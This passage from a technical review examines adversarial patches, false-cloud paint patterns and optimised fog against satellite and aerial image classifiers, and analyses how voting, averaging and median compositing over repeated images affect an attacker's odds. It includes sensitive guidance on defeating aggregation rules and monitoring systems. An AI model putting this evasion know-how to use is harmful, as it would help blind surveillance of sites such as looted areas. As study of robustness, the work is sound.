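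Researchers have since tested real patches on the ground, but against detectors that look for objects such as cars, and their results conflict. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) concludes that such attacks are a realistic threat, though lighting, weather, season and distance affect them. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches in a desert had no effect. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) is also about detectors. None of the three shows how often a classifier would mislabel a whole site on successive dates.

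Many classifiers now build on foundation models, large networks that developers first train on broad collections of images and then adapt to particular tasks. *GeoThreat* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attacks models that answer written questions about a satellite image. It uses substitute networks to design a faint perturbation meant to make the answer describe a different scene. The attack is digital and targets one image at a time, with a new perturbation for each.

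Most robustness tests of Earth-observation foundation models involve no attacker. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) applied twelve kinds of damage to images, including haze, blur, cloud, rotation and changes of scale. On scene classification, RVSA's accuracy fell from 84.6% to an average of 55.3%, while that of the larger version of GeoRSCLIP fell only from 97.4% to 91.8%. *RSPDBench* (Faruk, Reza and colleagues, 2026) simulated defects that remain in real satellite products, such as lost resolution, calibration errors and misaligned colour bands. The models least affected by lost resolution tended to be the most affected by calibration errors, and the same defect could hurt one model and help another.

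These tests can't show how a foundation model would respond to a patch. But models differ so much in their response to ordinary image defects that success rates from one DenseNet in 2018 are a poor guide to how often a patch would fool a current system. Faruk and colleagues keep the scene fixed and change one defect at a time, so any drop in performance must come from that defect. A repeat of the patch experiment could use the same method. Comparing a blank patch with an optimised patch in otherwise identical images would separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding the site.

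Some recent work uses many dates but has no attacker. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) uses a version of Functional Map of the World arranged by year to measure how well models perform as sensors and land use change. *TESSERA* (2025) describes a model that processes a place's whole time series, and reports that the model's internal representation stays consistent when part of a season is missing or clouds are dense. A missing image is a much milder problem than a patch that appears in every image and always favours the same wrong label.

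None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 attacks a classifier that sees the same site repeatedly. The closest is *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which attacks systems that compare images from two dates and finds that perturbing one image can change the prediction for the other. *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) lists reliable performance under attack as an open challenge even for single images.

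## What the physical world does to an attack across repeated views

Physical conditions change how a patch looks in ways that Czaja and colleagues did not simulate. If a printer makes the reds too dull, they are too dull in every observation, and an attacker who photographs a test print can correct for it. Haze and shadow differ between dates, so they can spoil the attack in some observations but not others. Fading and dirt build up over time, which weakens the attack in later images.

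### How many pixels the pattern gets

A patch's width in pixels is its width in metres divided by the ground sample distance. The table lists the width in pixels for the largest patch in the satellite experiment and for a car-roof patch the size of an A0 sheet of paper (1.19 by 0.84 metres).

| Ground sample distance | 50 m ground patch | Car-roof patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 167 × 167 pixels | 4 × 3 pixels |
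| 0.5 m | 100 × 100 pixels | about 2 × 2 pixels |
| 3.8 m (the monthly Afghan images) | 13 × 13 pixels | 7% of one pixel |
| 10 m | 5 × 5 pixels | 1% of one pixel |

At 0.5 metres per pixel, the attacker with the 50-metre patch controls the colours of 10,000 pixels. At 10 metres per pixel, the attacker controls only 25. The patch still covers the same share of the scene, so it may have some effect, but only through broad areas of colour. To control 100 × 100 pixels again, the attacker would need a patch one kilometre wide, with 400 times the area.

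Broad areas of colour can still lower a detector's confidence considerably. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee pasted three narrow patterned strips around cars in overhead photographs. They varied a penalty on colour differences between neighbouring elements of the pattern and measured the average drop in the *objectness score*, the detector's confidence that an object is present. The score fell by 33% with no penalty, by about 80% with a moderate penalty, and by 47% with a penalty so heavy that the strips were almost a single colour. A random pattern lowered it by 21%. Each strip was 400 elements long, but the whole photograph was only 256 pixels wide when it reached the detector, so resizing probably averaged away most of the fine detail.

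If one satellite takes all the images of a site, a pattern too fine for its camera to resolve fails on every date, so more passes don't give the attacker more chances. If several satellites contribute images, the pattern may work only in the sharper ones.

Small targets are also harder to attack with patches. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that an overhead camera can barely capture a small patch on a small object, while a larger patch hides the object. The paper instead attacks aircraft detectors by surrounding the aircraft with a pattern. An attacker targeting a whole site has more room for a pattern.

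### Alignment, viewing angle and shadow

A registration error moves the patch and its surroundings together. A classifier that reads one image at a time therefore receives the same picture slightly off centre, and an attacker can prepare for this by applying random shifts while designing the patch. Systems that compare the same pixel across dates are more sensitive to registration errors, because a badly aligned patch falls on different pixels each time.

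The position of the pixel grid matters even when the classifier sees one image at a time. Suppose the attacker paints a checkerboard of black and white squares, each ten metres wide, and the ground sample distance is also ten metres. If the pixels line up with the squares, the image shows the checkerboard at full contrast. If the grid is shifted half a pixel to one side, every pixel covers equal parts of black and white, and the patch appears plain grey. The attacker can't control where the grid falls on the next pass. Squares twice as wide as a pixel would solve this, since each would always contain at least one complete pixel, but a 50-metre patch fits only about six.

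Viewing angle has little effect on how a patch on flat ground looks. From 30 degrees away from straight down, the limit in the satellite experiment, the patch looks 13% narrower in one direction, which an attacker can easily simulate. Height is a bigger problem for the attacker, because in the same view a flat roof 20 metres up appears to shift about 12 metres relative to the ground. It shifts the opposite way when the satellite passes on the other side, so a pattern that continues from the roof onto the ground would be misaligned differently on each date. The building also hides up to 12 metres of any patch behind it.

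In Paris, the midday shadow of a 20-metre building grows from about 10 metres in late June to more than 60 metres in late December, long enough to cross a 50-metre patch. Czaja and colleagues required a high sun, which excluded such images. Many imaging satellites pass over at about the same local time on every visit, so the shadow returns to nearly the same place each winter. An attack that fails in shadow would then fail on a run of neighbouring dates, so these failures would be correlated.

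### Printed patches filmed from above

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, a team in Adelaide describes one of the first real-world tests of patches seen from above. With full knowledge of the network, they attacked a car detector built on YOLOv3, a version of the detector from the stop-sign dispute. They photographed a side street from a balcony 40 metres up and a car park from a drone at 60 metres, then used the photographs to design a separate roof patch for each place. For the side street, they also designed a ground pattern of three strips 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. A driver can park inside it without altering the car.

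The design method minimises the highest objectness score in each photograph plus two penalties. One penalty grows with a colour's distance from the nearest printable colour. The other grows with colour differences between neighbouring elements, because cameras and printers blur sharp transitions. During the design, the team varied the patch's size, brightness, contrast and noise, and rotated it by up to 20 degrees.

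They then printed the patterns on coated paper, placed them on or around three of their own cars and filmed the results. In their example images, scores above 0.9 fell to 0.32 and 0.40 for two cars with roof patches, and a score of 0.91 fell to 0.29 for a car with strips around it. At the team's detection threshold of 0.5, all three cars would have gone undetected.

Averages over the videos vary more. For parked cars, the table gives the average score with the patch as a share of the average without it.

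| Place | Car | Pattern | Light | Share of the score left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Sun | 25% |
| Side street | Grey | Roof | Shade | 26% |
| Side street | White | Roof | Sun | 29% |
| Side street | White | Roof | Shade | 20% |
| Side street | Grey | Strips | Sun | 43% |
| Side street | White | Strips | Sun | 75% |
| Car park | Grey | Roof | Sun | 51% |
| Car park | Blue | Roof | Shade | 21% |
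| Car park | White | Roof | Sun | 75% |

A car that scored 0.9 before the attack would keep about 75% of that score, or 0.67, so the detector would still report it. The white car's roof patch worked well in the street and poorly in the car park, but the two places differed in height, camera and patch design, so the test can't show which of these mattered. The attack still worked on cars in shade, though Woo and Lee list moving shadows and partly covered patches among the effects that still need study.

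The footage of patched cars contains 4,699 frames from the street and 1,084 from the car park. At 25 frames a second, the street footage lasts about three minutes and the car park footage 43 seconds. The thousands of frames therefore sample only a handful of conditions, whereas five satellite images from different seasons might sample five different conditions.

The team also ran the control that the satellite experiment lacked, pasting random patterns of the same size into photographs. A random roof pattern lowered the objectness score by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the optimised patches. Woo and Lee's digital tests suggest that covering the roof matters even more. They measured average precision, which penalises missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100%. It was 56% without a patch, 20% with a random roof pattern and 6% with an optimised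 one, so the random pattern accounted for most of the loss. The Adelaide team printed only optimised patches, so it is unclear how much of the effect on film came from covering the roof.

The strips worked better than the roof patch when digitally pasted into photographs of the street, but the roof patch worked better on both cars in the filmed physical tests. In the photographs, the strips lowered the score by 81% in the Adelaide test and 86% in Woo and Lee's, compared with 71% and 73% for the roof patch. Woo and Lee took their physical results from the Adelaide test, so the evidence for this reversal comes from one experiment with two cars.

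Woo and Lee suggest that the strips' effectiveness depends on their exact position relative to the car, while a roof patch always moves with it. They also note that objects can partly hide the strips. A car 1.5 metres high, viewed from 30 degrees off vertical, hides almost 90 centimetres of the ground behind it, over four times the width of a strip, so it could completely hide one of the three strips.

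The two Adelaide viewpoints were within 60 metres of the ground, whereas a satellite views the ground through the whole atmosphere from hundreds of kilometres up. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested patches against aircraft detectors in physical experiments at reduced scale. A scale model can keep the patch and the target in proportion, but it doesn't reproduce the atmosphere between them and a satellite, or the change of seasons.

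### Haze, weather and season

Haze adds pale light to every pixel, so the patch and the scene around it both lose contrast. This weakens both the attack and the evidence for the correct label. When the Adelaide team added simulated weather to their test photographs, the effect of the roof patch fell only from 71% to 62% in the street and from 88% to 77% in the car park.

The Adelaide team's roof patches were less effective when the design process included simulated sun, snow, rain, fog and autumn leaves. Even in test photographs with simulated weather, patches designed with weather lowered the score by 56% in the street, compared with 62% for those designed without it. In the car park, the figures were 69% and 77%.

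Woo and Lee repeated the comparison and concluded that simulated weather doesn't help. Their objectness scores support that conclusion, but their average precision figures contradict it. On ordinary photographs, a roof patch designed without weather reduced average precision to 6.0%, and one designed with weather reduced it to 4.1%. Designing with weather also reduced average precision more for both arrangements of ground strips, and when the test photographs contained weather. An attacker who wants a car to go undetected has more reason to care about average precision than about the average drop in objectness, so whether simulated weather helps is still an open question.

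The simulation may be part of the problem. Woo and Lee darkened some images by a random factor between zero and one, which turns a few of them almost black. A patch has little effect in such an image, and optimising for it may waste effort. Their simulated snow only brightens dark pixels, whereas real snow would cover the patch and hide it in every observation until the thaw.

Seasons also change what surrounds the patch. Green paint that blends into a field in June stands out against bare soil in November, both to the classifier and to anyone who looks at the image.

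### Fog that exists only in the image file

Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, use fog as the attack. Their method, FogFool, generates a natural-looking fog pattern and blends it into an overhead image so that the fog supplies 60% of each pixel value. It then adjusts the pattern in 20 steps to fool a classifier.

Most of the eight networks Zhuang and colleagues tested kept over 90% of their original accuracy in ordinary fog of this density. With optimised fog, the networks gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 97.7% of the images from one dataset and 99.9% from another. The researchers also designed fog on three networks and tested it on five others, where it changed the label of 52% of images from the first dataset and 84% from the second.

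The optimisation changes the fog only slightly, even though the fog looks dramatic. Each step moves a value in the fog pattern by at most 1/255, so 20 steps move it by at most 20/255, and blending reduces this by about half. The part that fools the classifier is therefore fewer than 10 brightness levels out of 255. It also varies at nearly the scale of single pixels, which are about 30 centimetres wide in one dataset. Nobody can shape real fog that finely, and even if they could, the wind would move it before the next pass.

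FogFool is therefore a per-observation attack. Zhuang and colleagues call it a "highly persistent threat", but their evidence is about how well it survives image processing. After a smoothing step meant to remove perturbations, it fooled one network on 68% of images, compared with about 23% for two standard attacks. They did not test it with real fog or on repeated images of a site. Fog does have one advantage for an attacker who digitally alters a sequence of images, because people expect haze to differ from one date to the next.

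### Paint, invisible bands and false clouds

Printers mix inks to match the colors people see. Many satellites also record light outside the visible range, where two paints that look the same green can reflect quite different amounts of light. The European Sentinel-2A satellite records 13 spectral bands, so an attacker who wants to control how a patch appears in its images has to choose materials by how they reflect light across the whole spectrum.

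In another project, the Adelaide group measured the light reflected by 80 exterior paints and calculated how each would appear in the 13 bands (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021, *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*). They then designed a pattern using only mixtures of these paints, with a penalty that kept each mixture close to an existing colour.

They attacked a program that detects images too cloudy to be useful. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth's surface at any time, and a satellite can save transmission capacity by discarding cloudy images on board. The European Space Agency's PhiSat-1 carried a neural network called CloudScout to do this. Du and colleagues trained a network of the same design, which uses three of the 13 bands to label a whole image as cloudy or clear. Their pattern makes the network label a clear scene as cloudy, so a satellite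 that discards cloudy images would never send the image to the ground.

The next table shows how often this worked on 400 clear test images, all of which the network had labelled correctly before the attack.

| Pattern | Bands the detector reads | Clear images labelled cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| One square, 2 km wide | 3 | 81% |
| The same, camouflaged for hills | 3 | 72% |
| The same, camouflaged for desert | 3 | 63% |
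| Four squares, each 1 km wide, close together | 3 | 38% |
| Four squares, each 1 km wide, spread out | 3 | 13% |
| One square, 2 km wide, redesigned for this detector | 13 | 4% |

The large square is 100 × 100 pixels at a ground sample distance of 20 metres, so it covers four square kilometres, or about 4% of an image ten kilometres wide. The four smaller squares have the same total area but work much less well, so an attacker can't easily split the pattern among several plots of land. Du and colleagues note that some solar farms and airports are larger than the large square. They tested the pattern only digitally because they couldn't afford to build it or arrange for a satellite to photograph it.

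Camouflage is possible because the detector and a human viewer share only the blue band. A normal colour image uses blue, green and red, while the detector uses blue, near infrared and a band at the violet end of the spectrum. The attacker can match the colours of the hills and still control the detector's other two bands fairly freely, though the success rate drops by 9 to 18 percentage points.

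A detector that read all 13 bands almost stopped the attack, even though Du and colleagues designed a new pattern for it. They suspect that influencing all the bands at once is harder. Paint makes this harder still, because the attacker can't change the mixture to raise one band without changing others. The attack still worked on 62% and 75% of images with the two larger networks they tried, which read only three bands.

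This attack removes observations instead of changing their labels, so any classifier that combines observations has fewer to combine, or none. Suppose a satellite passes over a site 30 times in a season and real clouds spoil 20 of the images. If the false-cloud pattern works on 81% of the rest, only about two images reach the ground. Everything else in each lost ten-kilometre image is lost too. The 81% is an average over many different scenes, and at a single site the pattern might work on nearly every clear date or on almost none. Du and colleagues did not test repeated images of one place.

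The damage is permanent only if the satellite deletes the image. A false cloud could also fool a cloud filter on the ground, like the one Christie and colleagues used, but an operator who keeps the original images can check them later.

### Wear and discovery

The Adelaide team's paper patches only had to last through filming, but a patch meant for satellite images might have to survive for years. Exterior paint lasts longer than paper, but Du and colleagues measured paint samples under even light indoors or in similarly controlled conditions, not after months of sun, rain and dirt.

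A patch that is barely strong enough to work will fail if it fades. In the three-pixel example, the joint patch reached exactly the increase it needed in two of the three observations, so losing 10% of its strength would make it fail in both. The attacker can either return to repaint the patch or make it stronger from the start, which also makes it easier to see.

People on the ground may also notice the patch. Lian, Mei and colleagues warn that patterns painted or pasted onto objects tend to arouse suspicion, and their patches can lie beside the target instead. Camouflage designed for an overhead image may not fool someone walking across a painted field, who sees it from a different angle and in much more detail. A flat roof hides the pattern from the street, but not from people working on the roof.

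Even a small risk of discovery adds up over a slow sequence. A patch that had a 5% chance each month of being found and removed would have only about a 10% chance of lasting 3.8 years, the average span of a sequence in Functional Map of the World. Removing the patch protects later images, but a system that combines old and new images would still use the earlier ones that contain it. By contrast, a sticker on a road sign has to last only until the targeted car has driven past, so finding it the next day would not stop the attack.

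## Voting and averaging over observations

The way a system combines its observations determines how many images a patch must fool and how long it must survive. The simplest rules need no training and ignore the order of the images. They include majority voting, *averaging* (adding up probabilities), and *median compositing*, which merges the images into one image before classification. For each point on the ground, median compositing takes the median of the pixel values from all dates.

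### One confident error

Suppose a classifier sees five images of a helipad and, for four of them, assigns a probability of 0.6 to "helipad" and 0.4 to "park". A patch fools it on the fifth, where it assigns 0.99 to "park" and 0.01 to "helipad". A majority vote gives "helipad", four to one. Averaging gives "park", the attacker's label, because the probabilities add up to 2.59 for "park" and 2.41 for "helipad", even though only one image fooled the classifier. Multiplying the probabilities would favor "park" by about 20 to 1.

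A vote avoids this by ignoring how confident each score is. *Using a Classifier Ensemble for Proactive Quality Monitoring and Control* (2018) proposes averaging the scores instead, because 0.49 and 0.51 count as opposite votes although they are nearly the same. Averaging can also help the defender if the classifier is more confident on clean images than on attacked ones. But an attacker who minimises cross-entropy keeps raising the target label's probability past 50%, so a successful patch may well produce confident errors, like the toaster sticker, which reached 99%.

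Median compositing works well against brief disturbances. If a pixel has the values 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 on four dates and a cloud raises it to 0.95 on the fifth, the median is 0.32, while the mean is 0.44. A patch that appears in fewer than half of the images disappears in the same way. If it appears in more than half, the composite shows it, probably more clearly than many of the single images do, because the median also removes the clouds and passing shadows that hide it on some dates.

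An attacker who can alter the image data can also shift the median without corrupting most of the values. If three clean values are 0.30, 0.31 and 0.33 and two others are corrupted, the attacker can set the median anywhere between 0.30 and 0.33. This range spans about eight brightness levels out of 255, which is about the size of the optimised part of the artificial fog in FogFool.

Compositing also depends on registration. Christie and colleagues note that the images in their dataset are not registered, so methods that need aligned images can't easily be used on them. When images are poorly aligned, the median mixes neighbouring parts of the scene, which would blur a finely patterned patch along with everything else. Some operators receive images that someone else has already processed. For example, Vincent and colleagues used Planet Basemaps, whose supplier uses undisclosed processing to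 reduce cloud, haze and other variation.

### What sequences add when nobody attacks

Summing over all images of a place raised CNN-I's F1 score by 0.060. A version of the network that also receives metadata, such as the date, the sun's position and the ground sample distance, gained almost as much, rising from 0.666 to 0.722. Extra images probably help more than these averages suggest, because the test set includes places with only one image, where summing has no effect.

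Voting and averaging both assume that a location has the same true label on every date. Christie and colleagues call their comparison unfair to categories such as "construction site", where some images may show no construction. Even with summing, CNN-I's F1 score was only 0.372 for "construction site" and 0.296 for "flooded road".

Vincent and colleagues' study of looted sites compares a vote over twelve monthly images with a model that takes the whole eight-year series as input. The best voting method used DOFA, a foundation model for satellite images.

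| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Preserved sites wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOFA, vote over 12 images | 76.7% | 67.0% | 7.4% |
| DOFA with a model of the whole series | 78.7% | 74.9% | 18.9% |

The test set has only 61 sites, so the difference in accuracy is about one site. False alarms rose from about three to about seven of the 35 preserved sites, so the whole-series model found more of the looting mainly by flagging more sites. It got steadily worse when Vincent and colleagues gave it shorter series, which is better evidence that the extra dates contain useful information.

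Voting over twelve images does not make a weak classifier accurate. ResNet20, a small network trained from scratch, reached only 54.7% accuracy after the vote. DOFA's 76.7% is also less impressive than it looks, because if its errors in different months were independent, it would need to be right on only about 61% of single images to reach that figure. More likely, DOFA is right more often than that but repeats its errors from month to month, since a pit too faint to see in one month is usually too faint to see in the next.

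Combining separate predictions also helps when real clouds, or false ones painted by an attacker, hide some observations, because the system can leave out the missing predictions. *Impact assessment of missing data in model predictions for Earth observation applications* (2024) tested this by removing whole data sources instead of individual dates. On a task with ten crop types, averaging separate predictions was 71.5% accurate with all the data, compared with 73.8% for the best method. Without the optical images, averaging was still 61.3% accurate, while the other method fell to 29.6%.

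### How a vote changes the attacker's odds

Let *p* be the per-observation success rate, and assume for now that success on one image makes success on another neither more nor less likely. With three images, the attacker wins a majority by fooling all three, with probability *p*³, or exactly two, with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). For any odd number *m* of images:

*P*(majority) = Σₖ C(*m*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᵐ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*m* + 1)/2 to *m*

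C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *m* images the patch fools. The table applies the formula to the targeted success rates of the 50-metre satellite patch, which are 19.2% when the patch is designed on one image and 53.1% when it is designed on four.

| Observations | Chance of a fooled majority at 19.2% | Chance of a fooled majority at 53.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 53.1% |
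| 3 | 9.6% | 54.6% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 55.8% |
| 9 | 1.6% | 57.6% |
| 25 | 0.02% | 62.3% |

Majority voting helps whichever side wins more than half of the images. It weakens an attack that succeeds on 19.2% of images and strengthens one that succeeds on 53.1%, though only slowly as images are added. *When is the majority-vote classifier beneficial?* (Zhu, 2013) derives the same 50% threshold for two-label classifiers, where voting works only if the average true positive rate is at least 50% and the average false positive rate is at most 50%. If the satellite patch's success rate on new dates is about 6%, the bottom of the possible range, voting over nine independent observations would almost eliminate the attack.

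With 63 possible labels, the attacker may not need a majority. If the most common label wins, four images labelled "park" beat three labelled "helipad" and two with other wrong labels. The satellite patch designed on four images also produced other wrong labels on 14.2% of images, leaving 32.7% correct. If no two of these other wrong labels ever matched, the attacker's label would be the most common among nine independent images about 69% of the time, compared with 57.6% under a majority rule. For the patch designed on one image, the chance would rise from 1.6% to about 9%. An operator can prevent this by requiring more than half of all votes for any label and sending the remaining cases to a person.

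### When the failures come together

A persistent patch makes independent failures unlikely, because the same network processes the same pattern in the same place every time. If failures were fully correlated, the patch would fool the network on either every image of a location or none, and voting would have no effect. The attacker would succeed at 19.2% or 53.1% of locations, however many images the system collected.

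Cases between these extremes can be described by *r*, the correlation between the outcomes for two images of the same location. It is 0 if the outcomes are independent and 1 if they are always the same. At *p* = 19.2% and *r* = 0.3, a patch that has fooled the classifier on one image of a location has a 43% chance of fooling it on another.

Correlation makes the share of fooled images vary more from one location to the next. The variance of a single outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of outcomes adds a covariance of *r p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the share among *m* images is therefore:

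*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) / *m*

For *n* independent images it would be *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of observations*:

*n* = *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Nine observations with *r* = 0.3 are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent observations. Each additional observation helps less, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 3.3.

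The next table shows the attacker's chance of success with nine images. The middle row assumes that the success rate varies by location and follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for such calculations.

| Correlation | Effective observations | Majority fooled at 19.2% | Majority fooled at 53.1% | All nine fooled at 53.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.6% | 57.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 13% | 54% | 10% |
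| 1 | 1 | 19.2% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

Correlation between failures most weakens a rule that requires all the images to agree. An attack on this rule would almost never succeed if the failures were independent, but a moderate correlation makes it about thirty times as likely to succeed. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves for a common model of correlated votes that any positive correlation raises the rate at which a unanimous vote approves something bad.

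The effective number measures spread and doesn't determine whether an attack wins the vote. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reports that later work on correlated voting found no single number that captures the effect of correlation without further assumptions. For example, two patches can both have an average success rate of 19.2% and a correlation of 0.3 but win at different numbers of sites. Patch A works on about 43% of images at 44% of sites and never works elsewhere. Patch B works on every image at 7% of sites and on 13% of images at the others. With nine images per site, patch A wins the vote at about 15% of sites and patch B at about 7%. With hundreds of images per site, patch B still wins at 7% of sites, but patch A wins almost nowhere because its success rate is below half at every site.

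*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general result for voters whose errors share a cause. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that the shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. When the votes come from repeated images of an adversarial patch, the location is a large part of that cause. With enough images, the attacker wins at locations where the patch fools the classifier more than half the time and loses at the rest. Extra images therefore protect locations where the patch works only occasionally, but they make the attacker's win more certain where it usually works.

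### What the satellite averages leave open

Czaja and colleagues published success rates pooled over all images, not the number of fooled images at each location. Suppose every location had eight images, the minimum in their experiment. An average success rate of 53.1% would then mean 4.25 fooled images per location, and a majority takes five. The share of locations with a fooled majority could be as high as 85% (4.25/5), if those locations had exactly five fooled images each and the rest had none. It could be as low as 6%, if those locations had all eight images fooled and the rest had four.

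The same calculation for 19.2% gives a range of 0% to 31%, which overlaps the range of 6% to 85%. The patch designed on four images would very probably win more votes than the patch designed on one, but the published averages aren't enough to prove it.

How the experiment counted the four images used to design the patch also matters. If the score includes them and the patch fooled all four at every location, then five or more images would be fooled at 6% to 25% of locations. The vote would be tied at four to four at the other 75% to 94%, so the result would depend on how the system breaks ties.

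Voting can also do worse than using one image. With nine images per location and a per-image success rate of 19.2%, a patch that fooled exactly five images wherever it worked would win the vote at 35% of locations. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that, when classifiers vote, correlated errors can make the majority's error rate higher than the average classifier's, but never more than twice as high. An attacker is unlikely to get such narrow majorities by accident, but one who knew the aggregation rule could aim for them by optimising the patch for just over half of the expected conditions.

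### Three cameras and one patch

The most direct test of redundancy uses several cameras at once instead of several dates. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) placed three cameras in a row, 70 centimetres apart, to imitate the front of a self-driving car. A separate copy of the detector YOLOv3 processed each camera's images. The researchers showed patches on a screen at three distances of two metres or less. They counted a camera as fooled if its detector reported the attacker's chosen object (a person, car, traffic light or stop sign) with a score above 50%.

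The researchers first designed patches with ShapeShifter, an existing method based on expectation over transformation, which designs a patch for one camera. They then used their own method, Transcender-MC, which renders the patch on three-dimensional objects and optimises it for all three camera positions together.

| Design method | Fooled all three cameras | Fooled at least one |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShifter, one view at a time | 22% | 51% |
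| Transcender-MC, all three views | 33% | 71% |

The failures were strongly correlated. If the three cameras had failed independently and equally often, a 51% chance of fooling at least one would imply only a 1% chance of fooling all three. The corresponding figure for Transcender-MC is 4%. Part of the correlation comes from pooling good and bad patches, and pooling easy and hard locations in a satellite test would have the same effect. ShapeShifter's patches for "person" fooled all three cameras in 48% of trials, while those for "traffic light" and "stop sign" never did.

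Răduţoiu and colleagues conclude that several cameras offer some protection, but less once the attacker optimises for all of them. That is right in absolute terms, since the share of patches that fooled every camera rose by half, from 22% with ShapeShifter to 33% with the attack optimised for all views. However, requiring all three cameras to agree reduced the attacker's success by a little over half in both cases, from 51% for ShapeShifter and from 71% for the other attack. Most of the attacker's improvement came from patches that had previously fooled no camera. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to optimising for several views. The paper gives both 22% and 26% as the share of trials in which a version with three-dimensional rendering but only one view fooled all three cameras. The 26% seems more likely, because the 22% appears beside a 51% that is also ShapeShifter's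 result. In that case, optimising for all views accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points gained.

Designing for several views mattered more when the viewing angle varied. When the researchers showed images of the "person" patches on a slightly rotated billboard, ShapeShifter's rate of fooling all three cameras fell from 48% to 3%, while Transcender-MC's was 22%. A car approaching a sign also sees it from changing angles, so this test is probably the better guide to a real sequence. The test is of little use for judging attacks on satellites, because all three cameras recorded the same moment in the same light. A patch needs to fool only two of the three cameras to defeat a majority vote, and the results don't include that rate. For Transcender-MC, it must be between 33% and 71%.

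A defender can also create extra views artificially. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) does this for radar images by generating the scene as it would appear from other radar positions and taking a vote over the classifier's predictions. Under the strongest version of a standard per-image attack, accuracy was 0% without the defence, 82% with a single generated view and 94% with a vote over ten. Without any attack, accuracy rose from 85% with one view to 95% with ten. The vote therefore added about as much accuracy with an attack as without one. The change of view removed the perturbation, and the vote then corrected ordinary mistakes. These were standard attacks, and the defence might work much less well against an attacker who optimised over generated views.

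### How many corrupted images a vote can absorb

If an attacker corrupts *k* observations, a label that would lead by more than 2*k* votes on clean images still wins. Each corrupted observation can move at most one vote from the winning label to a rival, which reduces the lead by at most two. This guarantee requires no assumption about probabilities. For example, if the clean vote is seven to two, two corrupted images can cut the lead from five to one, and a third can reverse the result.

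*Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) uses this argument to protect against tampering with training data. The method divides the training examples into separate groups and trains one classifier on each, so a single corrupted example can affect only one vote. The proof also works for observations if the classifier processes each image separately.

The guarantee covers an intruder who alters a few files in an image archive, a sensor fault on one date, or a banner that hangs on a roof for a week. The vote holds even if the attacker chooses the worst possible label for each corrupted image. An average is easier to overturn than a vote. If the classifier gives the correct label a score of 0.6 and a rival 0.4 on each of nine images, an attacker must corrupt five images to win the vote but only two to win the average.

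If every image contains a patch, *k* equals the number of observations, so no lead can exceed 2*k* and the guarantee gives no protection. The attack may still fail, but counting votes can't rule out its success.

Some defences apply the same voting to a single image. They hide different parts of it, classify each version and count the votes. This works against patches because a patch is small and can affect only some of the versions. It can still be hard to guarantee that a patch will not change the label. According to *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a defence called PatchGuard could certify only 47.6% of the ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. But a persistent patch stays in one part of the scene across dates, so it makes more sense to count votes over parts of the image than over time. An operator could do both by using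 such a defence on each image before combining the dates.

### Images from before the patch

Images recorded before the attacker installed the patch keep voting for the correct label. Suppose a system has *b* of them, all labelled correctly, and the patch works on a share *s* of the images that follow, while the rest get the correct label. After *n* new images, the attacker expects *sn* votes against *b* + (1 − *s*)*n*. To be ahead, the attacker needs:

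*n* > *b* / (2*s* − 1)

With nine earlier images, a patch that always works needs ten new images to outvote them. A patch that works 90% of the time needs 12, and one that works 60% of the time needs 46. At 53.1%, it needs 146, which is more than twelve years of monthly images. At 50% or less, the attacker can't expect to ever win a majority. A long archive therefore protects best against unreliable patches.

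A median composite has a similar delay, because the patch doesn't show up in the composite until it is in more than half of the images. Averaging the classifier's scores can make the delay much shorter. If the nine earlier images favour the correct label by only 0.6 to 0.4 and the patched images favour the attacker's label by 0.95 to 0.05, three patched images are enough to change the result.

The delay also depends on how far back the system looks. If it votes only on the last twelve monthly images, a patch that always works changes the result after seven months, however large the archive is. Including more old images in the vote would slow the attacker down, but it would slow the recognition of real changes just as much. A looted site would stay labelled "preserved" until most of the images showed the damage. Vincent and colleagues avoided this problem by voting only on images from 2023,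 by which time all the looting in their dataset had already happened. An operator who monitors sites for new looting can't choose the dates that way. Old images protect the system only if nobody has altered them, so an attacker who can reach the archive as well as the site could remove the delay altogether.

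## Systems that act on a single detection and remember it

A car approaching a stop sign can't wait until it has detected the sign in most of its images. Some sign-recognition systems accept a sign the first time they detect it and remember it until the car has passed. An attacker can make such a system report a sign that isn't there by causing a single false detection, but hiding a real sign requires preventing detection at every moment when the camera could pick it up.

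Suppose a satellite operator raises an alarm whenever a classifier detects looting pits in a single image. Someone hiding the pits has to fool the classifier in every image, while someone trying to cause a false alarm has to fool it only once.

### Tests on four commercial cars

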